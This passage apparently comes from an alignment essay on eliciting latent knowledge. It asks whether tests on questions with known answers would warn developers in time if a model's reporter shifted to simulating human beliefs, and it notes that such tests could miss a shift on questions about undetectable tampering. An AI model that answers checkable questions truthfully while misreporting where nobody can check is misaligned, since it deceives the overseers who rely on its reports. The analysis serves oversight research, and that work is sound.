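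Developers could also warn one another. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the writer nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates of progress each doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and suspects that the same change in training caused both. If shifts in their reporters were similarly staggered, the second company could have a year's notice, provided the first published its results and the two training recipes were similar enough.

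The argument against relying on partial warning is that it may come too late for a developer to respond. Christiano and colleagues worried that a method might fail when there was too little time to invent another. A developer that finds the failure on the day the model is finished would still have this problem, and if it has competitors, it may not be willing to keep using its old system for long enough to find a new method.

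A clean record is also weak evidence when the tests are likely to miss the shift. Suppose a developer thinks the next model has a 30% chance of being a simulator, and that the tests have a one-in-three chance of giving advance warning if it is. If no warning comes, the developer's estimate should fall only to about 22%. If the tests had a 90% chance of giving warning, it would fall to about 4%.

Whether tracking would catch the shift in time depends largely on whether a reporter starts simulating human beliefs on all types of question at once. If it does, a test on questions with known answers would catch the shift as soon as training ended. If the shift happens separately for each type, developers could halt in time provided it happened first on the checkable questions. If it happened first on questions about undetectable tampering, the tests would miss it, because nobody knows the right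 answers to those questions.
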